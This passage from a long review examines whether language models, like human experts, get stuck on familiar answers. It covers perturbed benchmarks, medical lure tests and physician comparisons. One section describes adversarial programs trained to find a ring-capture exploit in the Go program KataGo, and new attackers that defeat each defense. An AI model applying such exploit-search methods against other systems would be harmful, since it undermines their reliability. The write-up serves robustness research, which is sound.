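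| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting quotation marks around the question halved Llama 3.1 8B's score but hardly affected GPT-5's. Damaged words lowered the leading models' scores about as much as the small models'. In the typo setting, each word had a 50% chance of a typo, so ordinary users will rarely see drops this large. The drops also overstate the average effect because they reflect the worst edit of each type. Some edits improved scores, such as added context, which raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on GSM8K from 53.8% to 65.6%.

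Three annotators and an AI judge (GPT-5) checked whether the edits most likely to distort a question had removed any information needed to answer it. The judge found only five such cases in 2,400, including damage to the phrase "greater than." Even an edit that removes nothing necessary can make a question harder to read. Romanou and colleagues do not report how well people answer the altered questions, so the drops in model performance cannot be compared directly with human brittleness.

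A large drop in score may also have a trivial cause. On a benchmark of short programming tasks, damaging words in the questions reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damaged words into its programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run even when their logic was sound.

#### Separating brittleness from difficulty

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the edits. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

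total variance = (variance between questions) + (average variance between versions of the same question).

The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total variance. For example, two models might each answer ten versions of 100 questions and average 80%. One answers the same 80 questions correctly in every version and always fails the other 20. The other answers every question correctly in eight of its ten versions. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. But the first model's brittleness score is 0, because its failures depend only on the question, while the second model's is 1, because its failures depend only on the version. A user could learn which questions the first model gets wrong, but would not know when to trust the second model's answers.

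The brittleness score was around one half for most of the open-weight models, and lower but still above a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These scores are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once, so random variation in a model's answers to the same text also counts as brittleness. The score also depends on which edits the researchers chose, and harsher edits would raise it.

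The edits also affected which model scored highest. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, although closely matched models would sometimes swap places by chance. Someone who picks a model for a one-point lead on a benchmark may therefore be relying on how that benchmark formats its questions.

#### Whether reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to robustness. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on text damaged by typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Without reasoning, the damage lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%. Reasoning thus raised scores on both the original and damaged text, but reduced the drop only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

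One possible reason is that the damaged text also harms the reasoning. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning two to three points lower on a 100-point scale when the question contained such edits. Reasoning that led to correct answers also received higher ratings, but the judge's instructions included the correct answer, which may have influenced those ratings.

### Trying to create a mental set

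Luchins produced the Einstellung effect by having people practice one method on several water-jug puzzles. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried something similar with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They used six problems that need several steps, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, and six with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9. If the multi-step problems created a mental set, seeing them first should have made the models do worse on the shortcut problems.

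Haq and colleagues tested each model with two kinds of prompt. Scores on the shortcut problems rose or stayed the same in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B went from one correct answer to none. When told to reason step by step, models took three steps instead of one, which the researchers nevertheless interpret as a mental set. But the number of steps on solved problems did not depend on which problems came first, so the instruction to reason is a simpler explanation.

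The experiment could hardly have detected a mental set from the scores, because the long method also gives the right answer on the shortcut problems and a model stuck on it could still get full marks. To show that people were unable to find the simple solution, Luchins needed a final puzzle on which the practiced method failed.

The scoring is also flawed, because three of the twelve answers in the published list are wrong. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, the list gives 15 instead of 19. Two of the errors are in the shortcut problems and one is in the longer problems, so a model that solved every problem would match only four of the six shortcut answers and five of the six longer ones. GPT-4o got exactly these scores with step-by-step reasoning, whatever order the problems came in. It may therefore have solved every problem, so the study is not good evidence for or against an Einstellung effect in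 models.

### Removing the familiar answer

Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still answer medical questions when the expected answer was no longer among the options. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that they took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers." A clinical expert confirmed that the new option was the only correct choice in 68 of the altered questions. According to PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*, the researchers tested six models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and asked each to reason step by step.

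Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports 6 wrong answers out of 68 for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Meta's Llama. It does not make clear whether these are all of the models' errors on the altered questions or only those the change added. Either way, the models differed greatly, and a reasoning model was among the best. Reasoning may help more here than with typos, because the model can check each remaining option against the patient's symptoms.

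Bedi told PsyPost, in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, that the team suspected that models struggle with tasks that pattern matching alone cannot solve. The result fits that suspicion but has other possible explanations. Choosing "None of the other answers" requires a model to reject every other option, which is a different task from recognizing the right one. Models may also have learned to avoid this option if it is seldom correct in the exams they were trained on, even when they can identify the other options as wrong. Asking models for the diagnosis without giving them any options would help distinguish these explanations.

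### Swapping the decisive evidence

Chen and colleagues built MedEinst, a benchmark of paired medical cases in which the evidence itself changes, so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. It tests the Einstellung effect the most directly of these studies.

The researchers started with 226,814 patient records from DDXPlus, a data set that lists how probable each of 49 diseases is for each patient. They kept patients for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed in probability by less than half a percentage point, and used a language model to turn each record into a description in the patient's own words. A model then identified the phrase that best supported the correct diagnosis over the competitor and replaced it with a finding of similar weight that is typical of the competing disease, leaving the rest of the description unchanged.

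Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the altered case supported the new diagnosis, which left 5,383 pairs. Four experienced physicians also checked 1,500 pairs for plausibility, correct diagnoses and minimal editing, and 96.1% met the standard.

These checks make it unlikely that faulty cases caused most of the failures. But the physicians reviewed the cases without taking the test, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. Like the chess experts who had already seen the solution, reviewers who can see the intended diagnosis may also underestimate how hard a case is.

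#### The bias trap rate

Chen and colleagues measure the Einstellung effect by the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = (pairs with a correct control diagnosis that the model repeats for the altered case) / (all pairs with a correct control diagnosis).

For GPT-5, this is the 51.9% mentioned earlier. It solved both cases in 15.8% of all pairs, or 29% of the pairs with a correct control (15.8 divided by 54.3). In the remaining 19%, it changed its diagnosis, but to another wrong one.

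The following table, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results, shows what several models did with the altered case after diagnosing the control correctly.

| Model | Control correct | Repeated the old diagnosis | Gave the correct new diagnosis | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
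| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

A trap rate of about 50% does not by itself show an Einstellung effect. Someone who guessed at random between the two competing diseases in each case would get half the controls right and also have a trap rate of 50%. But after a correct control, this person would solve the altered case half the time, while GPT-5 did so only 29% of the time. The evidence for the effect is therefore that GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis much more often than it found the new one.

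The near-ties make this more surprising. If the original phrase favors a collapsed lung over a clot by 4 to 1, and the two diseases are equally probable overall, the rest of the description must favor the clot by 4 to 1. Replacing the phrase with one that favors the clot by 4 to 1 makes the clot about 16 times as probable as the collapsed lung. By the data set's probabilities, the altered case should therefore be easier than the control. In the models' training text, however, sudden chest pain in a young man with a family history of collapsed lungs may strongly suggest a collapsed lung, whatever the probabilities in DDXPlus.

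#### Blocked or missing knowledge

MedEinst does not show whether the models' knowledge was blocked or missing. Finding out would require a third version of each case that keeps the evidence for the new diagnosis but removes the lure, such as the relative's collapsed lung.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on the new diagnoses and also judged them, and at least two of them approved each one. These models usually accepted that a new diagnosis fit when told it, but usually failed to find it themselves. This suggests that in some cases they had the relevant knowledge but were blocked from using it. The evidence is weak, because agreeing with a suggested diagnosis is easier than thinking of it.

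Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the errors of three models, including its own, by what the models wrote while reasoning. Human experts checked a sample and largely agreed with the sorting. "Blindness" means the model never mentioned the decisive evidence, "underthinking" means it mentioned the evidence but did not analyze it enough, and "overthinking" means it explained the evidence away to keep the old diagnosis. About 35% of GPT-5's errors were blindness, 43% were underthinking and 22% were overthinking.

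If these figures are right, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive evidence in nearly two thirds of its errors. Making the model list all the patient's findings before diagnosing would then address only a minority of the failures. Fixing the rest would require checking whether the evidence fits the chosen diagnosis better than the alternatives.

### Are stronger models easier to trap?

Chen and colleagues argue that better models are more vulnerable, which they summarize as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness." In their view, larger models learn common patterns so well that they become overconfident and overlook contrary evidence. They point to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest on the control cases but had trap rates above 50%.

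The trap rate alone is a poor basis for this claim because it counts only repeats of the old diagnosis, and a different wrong diagnosis doesn't help the patient either. A model that picked one of the 49 diseases at random would repeat its old diagnosis about 2% of the time and so appear almost immune. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table, mainly because it so often gave another wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both found the new one 29% of the time.

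The same pattern appears across all 15 language models that Chen and colleagues tested without additional software. In their published figures, control accuracy has a correlation of about 0.49 with the trap rate and about 0.42 with the share of altered cases solved after a correct control. Models with higher control accuracy repeated the old diagnosis more often and also found the new one more often, because they gave fewer unrelated diagnoses. With only 15 models, both correlations could be due to chance, so the data do not establish that stronger models are either more or less brittle.

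Gemini 2.5 Pro does seem to have a specific weakness. It matched GPT-5 on the controls but solved only 20% of the altered cases that followed a correct control. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, solved even fewer, 16%, so specialized medical training does not guarantee protection. Vulnerability also depends on the disease. Most models had high trap rates for lung clots and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions such as anxiety and flu.

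Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent to reduce the effect. It makes Qwen3-32B list the patient's findings, look up what distinguishes the possible diseases, and check whether any expected findings are missing. It solved both cases in 24% of pairs, up from 12% for Qwen3-32B alone, and its trap rate fell from 43% to 34%. But its control accuracy also rose from 40% to 69%, which accounts for most of the additional pairs solved. After a correct control, it solved the altered case 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B alone.

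Even this improvement may not carry over to other kinds of atypical case. ECR-Agent had already worked through 853 cases from the benchmark's training set, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, so it may have adapted to this sort of edit. MDAgent, an older system in which several copies of the model debate the diagnosis, had no such practice and also solved 35% of the altered cases whose controls it got right. But it got only 30% of the controls right, and those may have been the easier pairs.

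The strongest models in these studies are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. None of the studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026, so the drops and trap rates may not apply to current systems.

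## Giving experts and models the same unusual cases

The paired test by Chen and colleagues has no human scores on the same questions, and without them a drop in a model's score does not show that people would have done better. Some researchers have compared professionals and models directly, but the results depend heavily on the conditions under which each worked.

### What a fair comparison needs

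In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies an old distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what someone knows or can work out, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who knows the answer may still get it wrong because the print is too small or the instructions are unclear. A performance gap between people and machines therefore shows a difference in competence only if neither side faces an obstacle the other does not.

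Firestone gives the example of images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. Part of this apparent difference came from the task, because the classifier had to pick one of its labels while people were free to say that the image showed nothing. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such images with a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had picked. People guessed correctly more often than chance, so they could see some of the same resemblances.

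A comparison between professionals and language models should give both the same instructions, time, tools and information. But even identical conditions can favor one side. A two-hour limit may force a doctor to rush but hardly affects a model that answers in seconds. A ban on reference books handicaps a doctor more than a model that has trained on many of them. A written case summary suits a model better than a doctor, who would normally examine the patient and ask questions.

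Experts and models must also answer the same cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd, points out that five of the six experiments compared the model with physicians from earlier publications, who had worked on different cases with different graders.

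In the remaining experiment, o1 and two fully trained physicians diagnosed the same emergency-room patients. Using only the information available on arrival, the model was right 67% of the time and the physicians 50–55%. At admission, when more test results were available, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that a model can match physicians on real patients. But the patients weren't chosen for having misleading symptoms, so the experiment provides little evidence about atypical cases.

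### Medical questions with built-in lures

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote a test called mARC-QA to produce the Einstellung effect. It has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and they built the lures in three ways:

- A familiar cue appears next to a fact that rules out the familiar answer.
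- A diagnosis or treatment seems obvious, but the information given does not yet justify it, and the right choice is to find out more. Of the 100 questions, 53 offer this choice.
- A measurement lies near the level at which doctors usually act, but the patient's circumstances make that level inapplicable.

One question about a patient without a brain mentions an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause bleeding in the brain. The familiar answer is therefore a brain bleed. GPT-4o reasoned that an abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) made a bleed possible, although no one could expect this patient's EEG to be normal. Kim and colleagues preferred the answer that asked for more history, since the patient's lethargy might have been long-standing. A skeptical doctor could object that vessels outside the brain can also bleed into the skull.

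To exclude failures due to missing knowledge, the researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five physicians then took the test online with a two-hour limit, an average of 72 seconds per question. Each model took it 15 times, with worked examples from another benchmark and instructions to reason step by step.

The physicians averaged 66%. The best models of the time scored about 50%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Several others did no better than guessing, and some specialized medical models scored close to zero because their answers were off topic. Firestone would probably call that a failure of performance, since a model's score is little evidence of its knowledge if it can't complete the test.

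The physicians' lead is less certain than it looks. Their average score has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. If that reflects differences between the five physicians, the 95% margin is about 15 points either way, and another group might score anywhere from 51% to 81%. The physicians' lead over each model was statistically significant, but the test compared results question by question, so it does not show how other physicians would do.

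The conditions were also unequal. The five physicians were three internists, a pediatrician and a neurologist, but the questions extended to neurosurgery, obstetrics and eye disease, which probably lowered the human score. But Kim and colleagues designed the questions around the suspected weaknesses of language models, and a test designed around the known weaknesses of doctors might have produced the opposite result. The researchers say they wanted to find out how models fail rather than measure clinical skill, and that doctors are unlikely to meet such questions in practice.

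It is also unclear how many of the models' mistakes happened because the lure blocked knowledge they had, since no question was also asked without its lure. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 recommended taking it on the forehead with a special cuff, which doesn't exist. The model may have made the same false claim without the lure, or it may have made up the cuff to support the familiar step of measuring again.

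Kim and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident. They varied the patient's age by a few days each time they asked a question, and used the agreement among a model's 15 answers as a measure of its confidence. They then calculated the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always repeats itself but gets half the questions right scores 0.5. One with the same accuracy and a confidence of 50% scores 0.25. The leading models agreed with themselves much more often than they were right, and smaller models were even more overconfident. The physicians answered each question only once, so there is no comparable figure for them.

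### The questions most physicians missed

Kim and colleagues looked at how the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did on the 20 questions, out of 100, that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. It was reliably right on nine (at least 11 correct answers in 15 runs), reliably wrong on eight (at most 4 correct) and inconsistent on three. On the nine it got right, the model generally kept to the stated facts and accounted for what they ruled out, while most of the physicians did not.

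The researchers take this pattern as evidence that the questions were sound, because they expect ambiguous or wrongly marked questions to produce inconsistent answers. But if the answer key were wrong, a model that always gave the correct answer would be marked wrong every time. Their check of the eight questions that both sides missed is more reassuring, since it found no systematic flaws.

The 20 questions may not have been unusually hard for physicians at all. Suppose that every question was equally hard, and that each physician independently had a 34% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least three of five would miss a given question is then

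10 × 0.34³ × 0.66² + 5 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66 + 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.22.

Chance alone would therefore produce about 22 such questions. It would also produce about five questions that four or more physicians missed, and there were three. If a lure had worked on most doctors, there should have been more questions that nearly all of them missed. Their mistakes look scattered, which fits haste or gaps in individual knowledge better than a shared trap.

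DeepSeek-R1's scores support the same conclusion. The model averaged 51% on the 20 questions that physicians missed and about 52% on the other 80, so the two sets were about equally hard for it.

Scattered mistakes are easier to correct by combining answers. A majority vote among the five physicians would have been right on 80 questions, 14 more than the average physician. Asking the same model again helps much less when it keeps giving the same wrong answer. The comparison is partly unfair because 15 runs of one model resemble one physician answering 15 times. A fairer test would combine the answers of five different models.

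### Newer models

Kim and colleagues used models available in late 2024. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran the same 100 questions on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a total of 71 configurations. The average score was 36.8%, well below the best scores from 2024. But only five of the configurations used leading proprietary models, and many of the others used small models. The average would be the same if those five had perfect scores and the other 66 averaged 32%. The average therefore doesn't show whether leading models still do worse than physicians.

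Warner and colleagues also found that the order of the answer options can greatly affect a model's score. Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 percentage points when they shuffled the options between runs, which is almost as large as the 14-point gap between the physicians and DeepSeek-R1. With a fixed order, Grok 4's scores differed by only 2 points. Shuffling affected GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less. Their scores differed by 5 points with shuffling and by 2 to 3 points without it.

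*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three more recent models with two physicians on a Chinese qualifying exam for prenatal ultrasound. All five answered the same 125 questions. Each model had one attempt per question, and the physicians could not use reference materials. The senior physician had more than 15 years of experience in the field, and the other had five to eight.

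| Question type | Questions | Senior physician | Other physician | Grok-4 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 125 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| Factual recall | 21 | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Descriptions of a clinical case | 20 | 95% | 65% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Linked questions with developing information | 47 | 94% | 77% | 96% | 89% | 91% |

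The overall differences were not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues emphasize the case descriptions, where the senior physician did best by a wide margin, and conclude that models are better at retrieving knowledge than at clinical reasoning. However, the linked questions also require reasoning, and all three models did better on them than the less experienced physician.

The senior physician's lead on case descriptions is also uncertain. Grok-4 got five fewer of the 20 questions right than the physician. In an exact test for paired answers, the probability of so large a gap by chance is at least 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The cases also may not have been atypical. Still, the exam shows why "human level" is a vague standard, since the same models scored below one specialist and above another.

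### Judging whether new information matters

Medical educators have long used script concordance tests to assess judgment under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new finding. The test taker decides whether, and how much, the finding makes the diagnosis or treatment more or less appropriate.

Experts often disagree about such questions, so test designers compare each answer with the answers of an expert panel. The usual formula is

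credit = (experts who chose this answer) / (experts who chose the most popular answer).

Suppose six of ten experts think a finding changes nothing, three think it makes the diagnosis slightly less likely, and one thinks it makes it slightly more likely. These answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points respectively. Because answers can earn partial credit, a score of 68% does not mean that 68% of the answers were correct.

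*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) applied this format to language models. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta (not the McCoy of "Embers of Autoregression"), led the research. The team collected 750 questions from ten sets. Nine of the sets had not been released before, which reduces the risk that the models had seen the questions in training. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained physicians.

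The first version of the study covered four models, and the published version covered ten. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully trained physicians.

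Many of the models' mistakes involved information that should not have changed their judgment. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions added an irrelevant finding, and that models treated it as significant about 90% of the time, which implies an unnecessary change of judgment on about 27% of all questions. Human clinicians usually recognized such findings as irrelevant. Models made a similar mistake in Mirzadeh and colleagues' arithmetic problems when they subtracted the smaller kiwis.

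The gap between clinicians and models may partly reflect how people normally communicate. Someone who mentions a new finding usually thinks it matters, so a model trained on ordinary text may treat a new finding as relevant. Clinicians know from practice that many test results change nothing, and some may also know the format of the evaluation. Telling both clinicians and models that some findings are irrelevant would show how much of the gap comes from assuming that new findings matter.

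The models also chose the strongest answers too often, especially those trained to reason. PcMED Project suggests that such training may make models less flexible. But o3, a reasoning model, had the highest score, so the training cannot be harmful in every case.

The scoring measures agreement with experts, so a panel that shares a misconception will penalize a correct answer. The risk is larger with a small panel. *ER-Reason* (2025), which adapts the format to emergency medicine, used three physicians because the work was time-consuming and required specialized expertise. Each physician makes up a third of the standard for judging models.

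### Complex heart operations

In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 15 detailed cases. Three senior surgeons wrote the cases and reference answers. Five other surgeons graded the models' answers on ten criteria, such as patient safety, without knowing which model had written each answer. The models included o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, all far behind current systems.

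Scores broadly fell as cases became more complex. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.88 and 0.91 on two cases that the designers rated 8 and 10 for complexity. On two cases rated about 14, they averaged 0.46 and 0.43. One exception was a case that required choosing the size of a ring for repairing a heart valve. It was rated only 9.3, but the models averaged 0.54.

This decline may not show brittleness, because no surgeon answered the cases, and surgeons might also do worse on the complex ones, perhaps by just as much. Several of the hardest cases involved rare heart defects present from birth, and the models may simply have lacked knowledge of them. The designers also rated complexity after the test, and the results, if they knew them, may have influenced their ratings.

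The surgeons' grading provides some evidence about human judgment. They graded every answer twice, before and after seeing the reference answer, and changed 7.6% of ratings from "yes" to "no" and 2.6% from "no" to "yes". For the valve ring, four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm, while the reference answer was 36–38 mm. After seeing it, the surgeons lowered 68 of their 250 ratings for that case.

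The surgeons had apparently accepted some wrong answers because the explanations seemed sound. A persuasive explanation can mislead even the expert who checks it. But approving someone else's answer is a different task from choosing a ring, and they might have chosen correctly without the models' suggestions. Some may also have deferred to the reference answer rather than discovering a mistake.

The graders agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.08 before they saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterward. A model's score on a single case therefore depended considerably on who graded it. If surgeons had also answered the cases, the same graders would have needed to judge both sets of answers without knowing which came from a model.

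### A trap for superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and can capture an opponent's group by surrounding it. Each game has a clear winner, so comparing experts with programs does not require graders or expert panels. The best programs have been stronger than any human since the late 2010s.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

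The attacking program's main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surround the ring from the outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Letting KataGo search longer before each move made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

People can understand and use this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the games. Without computer assistance, Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a strong human player almost certain to win.

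Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For each defense, they trained a new program to attack the improved Go program.

| Defense | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions that contain the trap | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers | 81% |
| Building a Go program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

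Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but new attacks defeated all of them. Most of these new attacks were still variations on the ring. The programs had learned to recognize particular versions of the trap without learning to judge surrounded rings in general. This is stronger evidence of brittleness than a low score on a new benchmark, because the programs played well in typical positions and kept failing after their developers had tried to fix the problem.

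The comparison with human players is not entirely fair, because the attacking programs practiced in a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. No human champion has faced an opponent with that advantage, and a champion would learn from each loss, while KataGo did not change during the match. Human players can recognize the ring, but they may have other weaknesses that an equally persistent opponent could find. In chess, even masters missed a winning line when a familiar one was available.

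### ARC-AGI-3 and lasting brittleness

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well people and models cope with unfamiliar problems. Players are put in small, game-like environments without instructions and have to discover what the actions do, work out the goal and reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that humans could solve all the environments, while leading models scored below 1%.

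These two results are on different scales. The models' score depends partly on how efficiently they act compared with people, so a model that solves an environment after many wasted moves gets little credit. And although people can solve every environment, a typical person may not solve all of them. Even so, the gap was very large and seemed to show that models could not handle new situations the way people do.

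By November, much of it had disappeared. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) cites ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

Firestone's distinction applies to the 30-point difference between Astra's two scores. If the adapted setup only removed an obstacle, such as an awkward way of presenting the game, 100% is the better measure of what the model can do. If the setup handled some of the memory or planning, it accounts for part of the higher score. Anyone using the model in the standard setup should still expect the lower score, whatever the model's competence.

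An improvement from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months is a reason not to treat any current failure as permanent. Five other physicians taking mARC-QA today would probably score close to the original group's 66%, but DeepSeek-R1's 52% describes one model from the time of the study. The script concordance and heart surgery results are likewise good evidence of weaknesses in the models tested, but weak evidence about models released since.

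A higher score does not prove that brittleness has disappeared, either, because whether a case is atypical depends on the solver's experience. If developers train a model on many games that come without instructions, those games become typical for it, and it may still fail on a new kind of problem. The Go programs similarly got better at defending against the attack they had trained on but then lost to variations of it. ARC-AGI-3 may be different, since its environments vary and a model could have learned a general method of exploring them, but the score alone cannot show how widely that method works.

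Showing that brittleness is lasting therefore requires evidence from several generations of models, with new cases each time. The Go research came closest to this by training a new attacker against each defense, but its programs date from 2024 or earlier and play only one game. The models that solved ARC-AGI-3 showed that language models can learn to handle unfamiliar interactive problems, but their success doesn't establish whether a persistent opponent could still find simple traps for them.

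## Evidence from eye movements, reasoning traces and model internals

A wrong answer rarely shows its cause. A chess player who misses the three-move win may have stopped searching after a few seconds, or may have kept returning to the smothered mate. A model that repeats an old diagnosis may have overlooked the new evidence or explained it away. Researchers have tried to separate such causes by recording where people look, grading the reasoning that models write, and examining activity inside neural networks.

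### Where chess players and radiologists look

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked chess experts' eyes as they worked on the smothered-mate position. Their later summary, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes two new groups of candidate masters. One group saw the original position, which allowed both the smothered mate and a shorter win, and nobody in that group found the shorter win. The other group saw the altered version, which allowed only the shorter win, and everybody found it.

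Players in the first group said they had looked for a shorter win after noticing the smothered mate. During that time, though, their eyes kept returning to the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares that mattered for the shorter win. Players in the second group at first looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then began to concentrate on the relevant ones shortly before they announced the solution.

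This suggests that the first group's problem was more than stopping too early, and that extra time might not have helped them much. Bilalić and colleagues propose that a familiar pattern directs attention to the features that fit it. The player then sees mostly evidence for that pattern, without noticing that they are ignoring the rest.

The distraction seems to persist even after the tempting solution is removed. Experts who saw only the altered position needed 37 seconds to find the win, while equally skilled experts who had first worked on the original needed 78. In the earlier chess experiment, the experts who tried the altered position had also seen the original first, which probably slowed them down.

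Sheridan and Reingold (2013) examined the limits of this effect in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, placing the best move in a different part of the board from the familiar one. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it to the end, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A familiar answer may therefore be most dangerous when it seems to work. Chess players can often see why a move loses by working out the reply, but a doctor may not discover a wrong diagnosis until the treatment fails.

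Eye movements show where people look but not what they notice. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists missed it, even though most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

Missing the gorilla was not a failure at the radiologists' task, because they had not been asked to look for it. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers on the subject, some of which used findings that matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality may be less likely to notice others. That is closer to the Einstellung effect, because the first finding interferes with the search for the rest.

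### Grading the steps of an answer

A model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer, is the closest thing to a chess player's spoken thoughts. Grading this text can reveal weaknesses that a correct answer hides. For example, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model may reach the right diagnosis without considering a full range of alternatives. Such a model could do well on typical cases and fail when the patient doesn't have the most common disease.

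*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of written clinical reasoning. Its scoring tool, REACT-AI, divides the reasoning into 13 parts, such as listing possible diagnoses, separating the most likely disease from the one a doctor must not miss, and recognizing uncertainty. Graders score each part from 1 to 3 by comparing it with written descriptions of each score.

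The parts belong to four domains: data gathering, interpretation, management, and reflection. The total is the sum of the four domain averages, so it ranges from 4 to 12, and the researchers convert it to a percentage:

score = (total − 4) / 8 × 100.

A response that scores 3 points in each of the first three domains and 1 in reflection has a total of 10, or 75%, the same as a response that averages 2.5 across all four domains. The overall score does not show that the first response lacks any recognition of its own uncertainty. Agha and colleagues also plan to analyze each domain separately.

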